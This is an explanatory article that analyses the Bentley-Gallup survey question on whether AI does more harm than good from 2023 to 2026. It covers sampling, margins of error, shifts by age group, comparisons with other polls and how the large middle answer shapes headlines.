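# Does AI do more harm than good? The Bentley-Gallup survey results, 2023 to 2026

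## What does the survey ask, and whom does it ask?

Every year since 2022, the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts, have surveyed several thousand US adults about the role of companies in society. In 2023 they added questions about artificial intelligence (AI). One of these asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Gallup has repeated it each spring since, with these results:

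| Year | Harm answer ("more harm than good") | Middle answer ("equal amounts of harm and good") | Good answer ("more good than harm") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% |

Gallup (2023), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) give all three shares for their years. The text of Gallup (2024) gives only the 31% and the 13%. The 56% is the remainder, so rounding could put it off by a point. Every year, the middle answer is the most common, and more than twice as many people choose the harm answer as the good answer.

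### A survey about business

AI is a side topic in the Bentley-Gallup survey, which measures what Americans think of business, including whether companies improve people's lives and whether they should take public positions on current events. According to Gallup (2026), the 2026 edition also covered price rises and workplace diversity. The intended readers are mostly managers, and Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) opens with the question of how executives can regain consumers' trust. Bentley and Gallup added AI as one of the new issues businesses were facing in 2023, and several of the AI questions are also about companies.

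The question itself is short. Respondents read "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and pick one of the three answers in the table.

Respondents have to interpret much of the question themselves. It doesn't define AI, so one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a driverless car. It also doesn't specify who would be harmed. Gallup discusses the answers as views of AI's effect on society, but the word "society" does not appear in the question. Someone who finds AI useful at work but expects it to eliminate other people's jobs has to decide which matters more.

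The published results also show no "don't know" answer, and the three shares add up to 100% in 2023, 2025 and 2026. A question about tariffs in the 2025 survey did include one, and 9% of respondents were unsure. Some people with no real view of AI probably chose the middle answer, though the published figures don't show how many.

Earlier questions can also affect an answer. A person who has just told Gallup that they have little trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, or that AI will reduce the number of jobs, may be more likely to call AI harmful. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because Gallup's reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 print questions next to the charts but do not give the order in which respondents saw them. The layout of the reports is no guide either, since the harm question comes after trust and jobs in 2023, before both in 2024, and between them in 2025.

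The surrounding AI questions also seem to differ from year to year. For 2023 and 2026, Gallup compares ratings of how well AI performs tasks such as driving a car. For 2024 and 2025, it compares how concerned people are about such uses. The share of people who said AI does more harm than good was higher in 2023 and 2026 than in the other two years. This is probably a coincidence, since asking about worrying uses should raise that share if it had any effect. But the 2023 to 2025 reports do not contain enough information to rule out a small effect from the surrounding questions.

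### How Gallup finds its respondents

The respondents come from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who answer Gallup's surveys repeatedly over time. The panel is probability-based, meaning that Gallup selects people at random and no one can volunteer to join. Gallup recruits members by dialing random landline and mobile numbers and by contacting people at randomly chosen home addresses. Members answer the business survey online.

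The people who respond never match the country exactly, so the last step is weighting. Gallup compares the make-up of its sample with the Current Population Survey, a large monthly household survey by the US Census Bureau, and gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. For example, if adults under 30 made up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each of their answers would count double.

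The Bentley-Gallup survey recruits people at random, which costs much more than an open online poll, but open polls can give badly wrong results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI, including this one, and left out all polls that anyone can join. In one such poll, a fifth of US adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust never happened. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Weighting by age would not have closed that gap, because the problem was who had signed up and how seriously they answered.

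Random recruitment can still produce a biased sample. Many people refuse the invitation, and weighting corrects only for the traits included in the weights, so people who join a survey panel may still differ from people of the same age who decline. A web questionnaire also misses people who are never online, whose views on AI probably differ somewhat from everyone else's. Gallup's published margins of error account only for chance, not for these biases.

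### Samples and margins of error

| Interview dates | Adults | Margin of sampling error (shares near 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–15, 2023 | 5,458 | ±1.8 points |
| April 29–May 6, 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 points |
| May 5–12, 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 points |
| May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 | about ±2.7 points (estimate) |

Bentley and Gallup publish the results some months after the survey. HR Dive dates the 2024 report to August 28, and the news outlet Semafor covered the 2026 results in late July in *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. A headline about what Americans think "now" may therefore describe opinion in early May.

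The margin of sampling error is the range within which a survey figure would fall 95 times in 100 if chance in choosing respondents were the only source of error. In 2025, 57% of respondents chose the middle answer, with a margin of ±2.8 points. If Gallup had asked every adult in the country the same questions, the result would most likely have been between about 54% and 60%. Shares far from 50% have smaller margins. For shares around 10%, such as that of the good answer, the 2025 margin was ±1.7 points.

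The usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and D is the design effect, a factor for the precision that a survey loses through weighting and other departures from a simple random draw. D explains an oddity in the table. The 2024 sample was larger than the 2023 sample, and yet its margin is wider. Working backwards from Gallup's figures, D was about 1.8 in 2023, 2.7 in 2024 and 2.5 in 2025. So the 3,007 interviews of 2025 were worth about as much as 1,200 from a simple random sample.

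By the same arithmetic, the estimated margin for 2026 is ±2.7 points if the design effect was the same as in 2025. This is lower than the 2025 margin because the sample was slightly larger. The design effect from 2023 would give ±2.3 points and the one from 2024 would give ±2.8, so the choice makes little practical difference.

The margin of error is larger for a change between two years than for a single year's figure, because both years' figures carry error. For 2025 and 2026 the combined margin is the square root of 2.8² + 2.7², or nearly 4 points. The eight-point rise in the harm answer is well outside that margin, but a change of two or three points in the middle answer would be within it.

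Margins are also wider for subgroups, such as young adults or Republicans, because they contain fewer people. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a group a quarter the size of the whole sample has a margin about twice as large. A September 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had a margin of ±2.9 points for all 2,140 adults and ±6.6 points for the 405 who identified with neither major party.

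Gallup warns in the 2024 report that margins of error are larger for subgroups, but gives no figures. If adults aged 18 to 29 made up a fifth of the 2026 sample, the margin for their results would be about ±6 points, and the margin for a change from the year before would be larger.

### An older question with nearly the same answers

Pollsters had offered Americans almost the same three answers long before 2023. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported a telephone poll of 1,005 adults and compared its results with those of a 1987 poll in which the firm Cambridge Reports asked the same question. In late January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Monmouth asked another 805 adults the same question by telephone.

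| Poll | More harm | Equal amounts | More good | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Reports, 1987 | 39% | 29% | 20% | 12% (remainder) |
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | 42% | 43% | 11% | 4% |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 41% | 46% | 9% | 3% |

The share expecting more harm hardly changed in 35 years. The share expecting more good fell from 20% to 11% by 2015, while the share choosing the middle answer grew by 14 points. Some of that growth may have come from people who had no opinion in 1987.

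The small shifts between 2015 and 2023 mean very little. Monmouth gives a margin of error of ±5.7 points for the 2023 poll and ±3.1 for the 2015 poll. Even the 2015 margin is too small, because it matches the formula for 1,005 people with no design effect, whereas the 2023 margin includes one.

The wording of these polls had respondents judge an imagined machine, whereas Bentley-Gallup asks what AI does now. The older question began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence" and went on to ask about the effect on society as a whole. In both Monmouth polls, the interviewers had just described AI as computers that can, in a manner of speaking, think for themselves. A person could consistently think that today's AI does about as much good as harm and that a machine with a mind of its own would be a disaster.

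Despite their different wording, the two questions produced nearly the same results in 2023. Monmouth found 41% for more harm, 46% for equal amounts and 9% for more good in January; Gallup found 40%, 50% and 10% in May. People may answer from a general feeling about "AI" and pay little attention to the tense of the verb. Or the differences between the polls (telephone or web, with a definition or without one, hypothetical or actual) may have cancelled out. One poll also had a margin of error of ±5.7 points, so a real difference of several points could have gone undetected.

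The older polls make it less likely that the 40% in May 2023 was due to a quirk of Gallup's web panel or sudden fear of ChatGPT. In 2015, when only 12% of Americans had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 42% already expected it to do more harm than good. Allowing for the change in wording, around 40% looks like the usual share choosing harm, which makes the 31% in 2024 and 2025 the more unusual result.

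## How have the answers changed since 2023, and why?

The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points in 2024, stayed at 31% in 2025 and rose by eight points in 2026. Both changes are too large to be due to chance. The combined margin of error for 2023 and 2024 is √(1.8² + 2.1²), or about 2.8 points, which is less than a third of the nine-point fall.

| Comparison | Change in the harm answer | Combined margin |
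|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | −9 points | ±2.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | none | ±3.5 |
| 2025 to 2026 | +8 points | ±3.9 (estimate) |
| 2023 to 2026 | −1 point | ±3.2 (estimate) |

These margins of error are slightly too wide, because the share who answered that AI does more harm than good was always well below 50%. The surveys could easily have missed a real shift of two or three points in 2025, so opinion may have changed that year even though the results didn't show it.

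The net score is the percentage giving the good answer minus the percentage giving the harm answer. It rose from −30 in 2023 to −18 in 2024, was −19 in 2025, and fell back to −30 in 2026. Most of the movement was between the harm and middle answers. In 2024 the harm answer fell nine points, while the middle answer rose six and the good answer three. In 2026 the middle answer fell five points and the good answer three. These are net changes, and some people surely moved against the trend.

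The 2026 totals are statistically indistinguishable from those of 2023, so comparing only those two surveys shows no detectable change in Americans' views on AI.

### Young adults turned negative as older adults calmed down

The mix of people who say AI does more harm than good has changed since 2023. Among adults aged 18 to 29, 30% said so in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, according to Gallup. Their figure was ten points below that of the whole population in 2023 and eight points above it in 2026.

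The fall in 2024 came from older adults. The share saying AI does more harm than good dropped by at least seven points in every age group over 30, and Gallup found the largest drop, from 47% to 34%, among people aged 45 to 59. The three-point dip among young adults that year was well within the margin of error for such a small group.

We can roughly estimate how far the two age groups moved apart by assuming that under-30s are a fifth of adults. The national figure is then one fifth of their figure plus four fifths of the figure for older adults. For 2023, 40 = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (older adults), which gives 42.5% for older adults. The last column below is calculated this way, not taken from the published results.

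| Year | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 30 and over (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 30% | 42–43% |
| 2024 | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| 2025 | 31% | 36% | 30% |
| 2026 | 39% | 47% | 37% |

Changing the assumed share from 20% to 18% or 22% moves the 2023 and 2026 figures for older adults by less than half a percentage point.

The calculation suggests that the national figure changed little in 2025 because opposite changes among younger and older adults cancelled out. Young adults became nine points more negative that year, while older adults probably became slightly less negative. The nine-point rise is only just outside the combined margin of error for young adults, which is about eight points if they made up a fifth of each sample. But the further rise of 11 points in 2026 makes it much less likely that the 2025 result was due to chance.

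The share of adults who say AI does more harm than good rose eight points in 2026, and people over 30 account for nearly six of those points. Within that age group, the share rose by about seven points. Gallup reports that the rise was largest among young adults, and news coverage focused on them, but they account for only about two of the eight points because they are a small part of the population. People over 30 were still less negative in 2026 than in 2023, by a margin that chance probably doesn't explain.

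The 18-to-29 group also gains new members each year, but they cannot account for the change by themselves. People aged 18 to 20 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey, and they make up about a quarter of the group. If the other three quarters had stayed at 30%, about 98% of the newcomers would have had to choose the harm answer to bring the group to 47%. Many people who were already adults in 2023 must have changed their minds.

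### Trust and jobs

Bentley and Gallup ask two other AI questions every year, one about trust in businesses to use AI responsibly and one about the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

| Year | Harm answer | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 21% | 75% |
| 2024 | 31% | 23% | 75% |
| 2025 | 31% | 31% | 73% |
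| 2026 | 39% | 27% | 79% |

The answers to the three questions moved together only in 2026, which suggests that they don't all measure one general feeling about AI. In 2024 the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points, while trust barely changed and job expectations stayed the same. In 2025 trust rose by eight points and the harm share didn't change. By 2026 the harm share was back to its 2023 level, but trust was still six points higher than in 2023.

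The 2026 changes were sharper among young adults. The share expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75%, the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Most of the young adults' shift on jobs came from a loss of optimism. In 2025, 14% of them thought AI would increase the number of jobs, more than in any other age group. A year later only 5% did.

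### Possible reasons for the fall in 2024

These data don't establish why the answers changed. The published questions cover what people think of AI, not why they changed their minds, and many things happened between surveys. Gallup's reports compare only the totals for each year. Gallup could learn more by following the same panel members over time to see whether the people who became worried about jobs also switched to the harm answer.

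The fall in 2024 is harder to explain, because neither trust nor job expectations moved much that year. People may have become used to AI. Bentley University's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) suggested that a "knowledge deficit" might explain the low trust in businesses. If so, attitudes should improve as people learn more.

In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, two of the university's researchers later gave similar explanations for the growth in trust. Information systems researcher Mareike Möhlmann thought that exposure and use seemed to be fostering trust. Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought there were several likely causes, including first-hand experience, better technology and a growing number of positive uses.

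Both were commenting on trust, which rose mostly in 2025, a year after the share saying AI does more harm than good fell. Familiarity could still have affected the two answers at different speeds. It could also explain why young adults' answers hardly changed in 2024, if they already knew AI well. But it does not explain why young adults then became much more negative.

Another possibility is that the 2023 survey, conducted less than six months after ChatGPT's release, caught a temporary rise in alarm. Monmouth's 2015 poll counts against this, since its result was nearly the same as in 2023. A drop in alarm should also have appeared in other surveys, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported almost no change between 2023 and 2024 in the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. That question is worded quite differently, though, so people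 may have stayed uneasy while becoming less sure that AI does more harm than good.

### Possible reasons for the rise in 2026

Fear for jobs is the best-supported explanation for the 2026 rise in the share of people who say AI does more harm than good. The share expecting job losses rose six points that year, and nine points among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%. An independent poll, Quinnipiac University (2026), found a larger rise in the share of adults expecting AI to decrease job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

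Marco Marabelli, a professor of information systems at Bentley, applies this explanation to young people. In comments published by the university, he says students and young professionals fear that their future depends on how much companies replace people with AI.

If expecting job losses were enough to make people call AI harmful, young adults should be among the least negative. In each year with a published figure, Gallup found them less likely than the average adult to expect job losses: about two-thirds against 75% in 2023, 62% against 73% in 2025, and 75% against 79% in 2026. A CBS News and YouGov poll (2026), from the same month as that year's Gallup survey, also found younger people somewhat less pessimistic about jobs. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, as the most pessimistic.

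Marabelli's account could still be right despite this objection, because people can expect job losses without fearing them. A retired person and a student may both predict that AI will reduce the number of jobs, but the student has more reason to be afraid because they still have to find a first job. The Gallup question is about the total number of jobs in the country, so it does not measure this fear.

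Fear for jobs may have added to young adults' growing negativity about AI in 2026, but it probably didn't start it. They had already become more negative in 2025, when they were no more worried about job losses than two years before. Gallup also found that trust in businesses' use of AI had risen in every major demographic group.

Marabelli also suggests environmental concern as a reason. He argues that young people care more about the environment than older people do, and that AI's data centers need large amounts of electricity and water. In 2024, 16% of young adults thought businesses had a positive impact on the environment, compared with 29% of people aged 60 and over. But young adults were less likely to call AI harmful that year than in any other year of the survey. Because their concern about the environment predates the later change, it can explain that change only if they came to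 associate it more with AI.

Some evidence suggests that they did. *The More People Learn About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Politico survey in which 41% of adults said they would oppose a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January 2026. That figure covers adults of all ages, though, and people can object to a data center for reasons other than AI, such as noise or electricity bills.

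Young adults' dislike also extends to uses of AI that have little to do with their own careers. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) shows that two-thirds of them had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements in the 2026 survey, compared with 38% of people aged 45 to 59. Nearly eight in ten adults had recently seen an ad that looked AI-made. People may be judging AI partly by what companies show them, not only by the tools they choose to use. A single year of data can't show whether this contributed to the rise.

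Disappointment with AI's abilities looks like a weaker explanation. In 2026, fewer Americans thought AI was worse than people at driving a car (down seven points from 2023), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). More now see AI as roughly equal to people at these tasks. A higher opinion of AI's abilities may make job losses seem more likely.

### Do people like AI less the more they know about it?

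Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, concluded from the 2026 results that the more people learn about AI, the less they seem to want it. The share of adults who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who say AI does more harm than good also rose over that period.

Two national figures can rise together without either affecting the other. Wilkins's claim is about people who learn more, so a better test is to compare people who know more with people who know less. Contrary to Wilkins's claim, Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable were generally less likely to be concerned about AI's effects.

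Among the 9% of adults who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI, 31% said it does more harm than good, the same share as among all adults. They were more likely to say it does more good than harm (22% against 13%) and less likely to say it does equal amounts of both. Knowledge seems to go with firmer opinions, and more often favorable ones. Still, nearly seven in ten of this group had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

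Even the most knowledgeable respondents leaned towards harm by nine points, but that lean is uncertain. Gallup surveyed only about 525 of them, and for a group of that size the margin of error on the gap between two answers is roughly ten points.

The comparison also relies on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which may not match what they understand. Men were more likely than women to call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable (72% against 57%), and people over 60 were far less likely to do so than younger adults. The link between knowledge and attitudes may therefore partly reflect differences in sex and age. It could also have changed since 2024, when young adults were the least negative age group.

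The knowledgeable group grew by six points, which also limits how much of the rise learning could explain. Even if all of that growth came from people who switched to the harm answer, it would account for only six of the eight points.

The opposite idea, that use builds trust, fits the years up to 2025 but fits later results poorly, because Americans kept using AI more as they became more negative about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put the share who use chatbots at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed slightly. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

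Young adults are the clearest counterexample to the idea that using AI makes people view it more favorably. Earlier CBS News polls found that younger people used AI more than older people and were more likely to report a good understanding of it, yet in Gallup's survey they have become the most negative age group. Using AI might still make people somewhat more favorable than they would otherwise be, but worries about jobs or the environment may outweigh that effect. Some people may also use AI every day because a course or an employer expects it, and resent it for that reason.

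## What does it mean that about half choose the middle answer?

Most people who say AI does equal amounts of harm and good probably have mixed views, and a smaller number probably have no real opinion. Gallup doesn't ask why people choose that answer, so the evidence comes from other questions and other polls.

### What people may mean by "equal amounts"

Some people who choose the middle answer may have compared AI's benefits and harms, such as helping doctors and eliminating some workers' jobs, and judged them about equal. Others may see large benefits and large harms but have no way to compare them. People with no opinion may choose the middle because it commits them to the least.

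The middle answer also suits people who think AI has little effect, since they would see equally little harm and good. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 30% of adults thought AI affected their daily lives only a little, and 17% thought it didn't affect them at all. In October 2023, an Elon University (2024) poll asked about AI's future effect on areas such as schools, elections and healthcare, with "equally positive, negative", "little or no impact" and "not sure" as separate answers. In every area, about a quarter of adults or more chose "little or no impact" or "not sure". Many such people would probably choose the middle answer in Gallup's survey.

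Gallup has described the middle group in different ways. It wrote in 2024 that most Americans believe AI has a "net neutral effect", but in 2026 that many recognize both its benefits and its risks. These attitudes differ, because a person with mixed views may feel strongly about both sides. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) links "partly/partly" answers to this kind of ambivalence rather than to indifference. "Equal amounts of harm and good" names both sides, so it seems closer to "partly/partly" than to "neither".

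Many Americans hold mixed views. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 59% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm for medical advances, while 54% expected it to do more harm than good in education. The two figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of adults gave both answers, and the real share is probably much higher. People with mixed views have no obvious answer to a question about AI as a whole.

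Gallup's 2024 results also allow a rough description of the middle group. Gallup published the views on jobs and trust of people who gave the harm answer and people who gave the good answer, so the middle group's figures can be estimated from the national totals. For jobs, 75 = 0.31 × 88 + 0.13 × 59 + 0.56 × (middle group), which gives about 72% for the middle group.

| Answer in 2024 | Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly |
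|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 88% | 55% |
| Equal amounts (calculated) | about 72% | about 25% |
| More good than harm | 59% | 16% |

Most people who chose the middle answer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so choosing it doesn't mean being relaxed about AI. But they were much less distrustful of businesses than people who said AI does more harm than good, and closer on that question to people who said it does more good than harm.

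### How many have no opinion?

Gallup reports no "unsure" share for its AI question, but it does for the tariff question in the 2025 survey, which gives some idea of how adults might have answered the AI question with different choices. In Bentley-Gallup (2025), 53% of adults said increased tariffs do more harm than good for the US economy, 22% said more good than harm, 16% said an equal mix, and 9% were unsure. The report doesn't list the answer choices for the tariff question, but since this was a web survey, "unsure" was almost certainly one of them.

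The same people, in the same week, were far more willing to take a side on tariffs than on AI. The middle and "unsure" answers on tariffs together came to 25%, compared with 57% for the middle answer on AI, so the "unsure" answer can't explain most of the difference.

The difference in topics probably matters more. The tariff question covers only economic effects, whereas the AI question covers everything AI does. Tariffs also divide the parties sharply, so people who haven't thought much about them can follow their party. That is harder with AI because the parties are closer together. Roser notes that in the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

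The best evidence that middle answers can hide a lack of opinion comes from Britain. *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) used face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in 2008. Each person answered one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology, or the benefits and dangers of genetically modified food. Anyone who chose a "neither/nor" answer, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", then had to say whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one.

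Depending on the topic, 69% to 84% of the people who had chosen the middle answer turned out to have no opinion. Only 13% to 26% were truly neutral. People who hid their lack of opinion this way tended to be more interested in politics or science than those who said "don't know". Sturgis and colleagues think the people who chose the middle were embarrassed to admit having no view on a subject they felt they should know about.

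When the researchers repeated two of the questions and offered half the respondents an explicit "don't know" answer, the share choosing "neither/nor" hardly changed. On the European Commission, 25% chose "neither/nor" when "don't know" wasn't offered and 24% when it was. On genetically modified food, the shares were 28% and 25%. Gallup's middle group might therefore stay large even if Gallup added "don't know" to its AI question.

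These percentages are probably much too high for AI, though. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics and expected less hidden ignorance on familiar ones, and most Americans consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI. The wording also matters, because a person with no opinion of the European Commission can truthfully say they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it, whereas "equal amounts of harm and good" is a claim about the world. In older experiments where the middle answer took a definite position, offering it reduced "don't know" responses by only about two points on average.

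The middle answer is also popular among people who are very likely to have an opinion. In 2024, about 47% of adults who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI chose it (calculated by subtraction), compared with 56% of all adults.

If people without an opinion account for all nine of those points, they make up about one adult in ten. In Quinnipiac's telephone polls, which offer no middle answer, 18% gave no opinion about AI's effect on their daily lives in April 2025, and 11% gave none in March 2026. On these figures, people with no opinion would make up between a sixth and a third of the middle group. The estimate is rough because knowledgeable people differ from others in many ways and some people without an opinion will pick a side at random.

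Gallup could find out more by first asking whether people have an opinion about AI's effects. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that such a question typically raises the share of "don't know" responses by 20 to 25 percentage points, though by much less on a very familiar topic.

### What happens when a poll leaves out the middle answer

Researchers have tested the effect of middle answers by offering them to only a random half of respondents. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in the United States with several political questions, including whether marijuana laws should be stricter, less strict or the same as now. Offering the middle answer raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 points, according to Kalton and Schuman. In experiments by Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), the increase was between 15 and 49 points.

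It is less clear whether offering a middle answer changes the balance between the two sides. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, it drew people from both sides in proportion to their size, so the balance stayed the same. A later mail survey, which people filled in themselves as they do Gallup's, produced similar results. But the balance shifted in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues. George Bishop (1987) also found small shifts, but in no consistent direction.

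In 2026, 81% of the people who took a side in Gallup's survey gave the harm answer (39 of 48 percentage points). If the people who chose the middle answer split the same way, a poll without that option should find about four negative answers for every positive one.

Actual polls without a middle answer are much less lopsided. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 Ipsos poll that asked whether AI is good or bad for society and for the respondent personally. The table compares these results with Gallup's and Pew's. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

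| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Effect on their daily lives | 44% | not offered | 38% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Effect on their daily lives | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 2026 | AI in general | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Their own concern or excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Effect on their daily lives | 53% | not offered | 34% |
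| Ipsos, October 2026 | Effect on society | 57% | not offered | 42% |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | Effect on them personally | 49% | not offered | 50% |

The September figures, from Quinnipiac University, are within the margin of error of those from March. Roser's comparison of five surveys includes another, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which questioned 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and also found more negative than positive views.

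If the Quinnipiac and Gallup questions measured exactly the same thing, removing the middle answer would raise the negative share in spring 2026 from 39% to 55%, the positive share from 9% to 34%, and the share with no opinion from zero to 11%. More of the 52% who chose the middle answer would therefore lean towards good (25 percentage points) than towards harm (16 points), and the other 11 points would have no opinion.

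But the two questions don't measure the same thing:

- **Personal or general.** Quinnipiac asks about people's own lives, and Gallup asks about AI as a whole. In the Ipsos poll, AI did eight points better when people judged its effect on themselves than when they judged its effect on society.
- **Future or present.** Quinnipiac asks what AI *will* do, and Gallup asks what it *does*. Someone may see little harm so far but expect to lose their job in five years.
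- **Telephone or web.** Quinnipiac's interviewers can record that someone has no opinion. People may also be less frank with an interviewer than on a web form.

The nine-point gap between the 25 points for good and the 16 for harm is only slightly larger than its margin of error of roughly seven points, so chance may also explain part of it.

The Ipsos question about society matches Gallup's better because it concerns society as a whole, is in the present tense and went to members of an online panel. The same subtraction would put 18 points of Gallup's middle group on the negative side, 33 on the positive side and 1 with no opinion. Ipsos asked five months later and used "good" and "bad" instead of "good" and "harm", so these numbers aren't exact either. Still, wording effects would have to be very large to turn a four-to-one split into 57% against 42%. The middle group is probably much less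 negative than the people who take a side.

Pew's results show that the middle group can also lean toward the negative. Pew and Gallup found the same positive share, 9%, but Pew's middle group was 15 points smaller and its negative group 13 points larger. A person can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more worried than excited, perhaps because the harms seem harder to undo. Many people in Gallup's middle group may call AI good on balance when they have to choose, and many may also be more concerned than excited about it.

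Two studies suggest that polls should keep the middle answer rather than push people to choose a side. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, asked people who had chosen a middle answer which way they leaned. Counting them with the side they named made the measurements less accurate, so the researchers concluded that these people belonged in the middle. Wang and Krosnick (2020), in *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity*, examined six telephone surveys and found that leaving out "about equally", which is close to Gallup's wording, made the data worse.

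### How grouping the answers changes the headline

Because the middle group is so large, adding it to one side or the other can produce accurate headlines that are almost opposite. In 2026, 91% of adults thought AI does at least as much harm as good, and 61% thought it does at least as much good as harm.

| Year | At least as much harm as good | At least as much good as harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90% | 60% |
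| 2024 | 87% | 69% |
| 2025 | 88% | 69% |
| 2026 | 91% | 61% |

Both columns only regroup the same answers. The 91% is everyone except the 9% who said AI does more good than harm, and the 61% is everyone except the 39% who said it does more harm than good. The choice of column also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. The first column never changes by more than three points from one year to the next, while the second rises by nine points and later falls by eight.

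Gallup combined the good and middle answers in this way in its 2023 report. It wrote that Black and Asian Americans had a more positive view of AI's benefits, because 70% of Asian and 67% of Black adults gave one of these two answers, compared with 60% of Hispanic and 59% of white adults. These figures show only that fewer Asian and Black adults gave the harm answer (30% of Asian and 33% of Black adults, compared with 40% of Hispanic and 41% of white adults). Only 10% of all adults gave the good answer that year, so most of the Asian and Black adults in the combined group had probably said that AI does as much harm as good.

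By contrast, one heading in the 2025 report reads "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", although 57% chose the middle answer and only 31% chose the harm answer. The heading is true only of people who took a side. The chart on the same page has a more accurate title, which calls Americans "largely neutral" but says they see more harm than good.

News coverage can leave out the middle group. According to Bentley University's *In the news*, a Forbes article used the survey to expose an "AI trust gap", with only 9% of Americans believing AI will do more good than harm. The percentage is right, but the question was about what AI does now, not what it will do. A reader who doesn't know about the middle answer could easily assume that the other 91% expect more harm than good.

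## What do the results say about public perception of AI risk?

The Bentley-Gallup question shows whether people think well or badly of AI overall, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they think it is. A judgment of risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the question covers neither. Respondents also decide for themselves which harms count, when they might happen and who would suffer them. Someone annoyed by AI-made advertisements and someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity can both say it does more harm than good.

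It is also unclear how people should count an unlikely but enormous harm. Suppose someone finds AI useful today but sees a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe within 30 years. They could reasonably say that AI does more good than harm, because nothing terrible has happened yet, or that it does more harm than good, because even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs a lot of convenience.

### What people who call AI harmful also believe

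In the 2024 Bentley-Gallup survey, people who said AI does more harm than good were especially likely to expect job losses (88%) and to not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly (55%). The survey had no question about human extinction or losing control of AI, so it can't show whether these people were also more likely to have those fears.

The same figures also show what share of people with each worry said AI does more harm than good. About 27% of all adults both said this and expected job losses (0.31 × 88%). Since 75% of all adults expected job losses, only about 36% of that group said AI does more harm than good (27 ÷ 75). The other rows below use the same method.

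| Belief in 2024 | Share who said AI does more harm than good (calculated) |
|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | about 36% |
| AI will not reduce the number of jobs | about 15% |
| No trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly | about 52% |
| At least a little trust | about 21% |

Most people who expected job losses still didn't say that AI does more harm than good. Complete distrust of businesses predicted that answer better, though even the people who felt it were split nearly in half.

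Worries about specific uses of AI were even more common. In 2024, 85% of adults were extremely or somewhat concerned about AI making hiring decisions, 83% about it driving vehicles and 80% about it recommending medical advice. Even homework help, the least worrying of the six uses in the survey, concerned two-thirds of adults.

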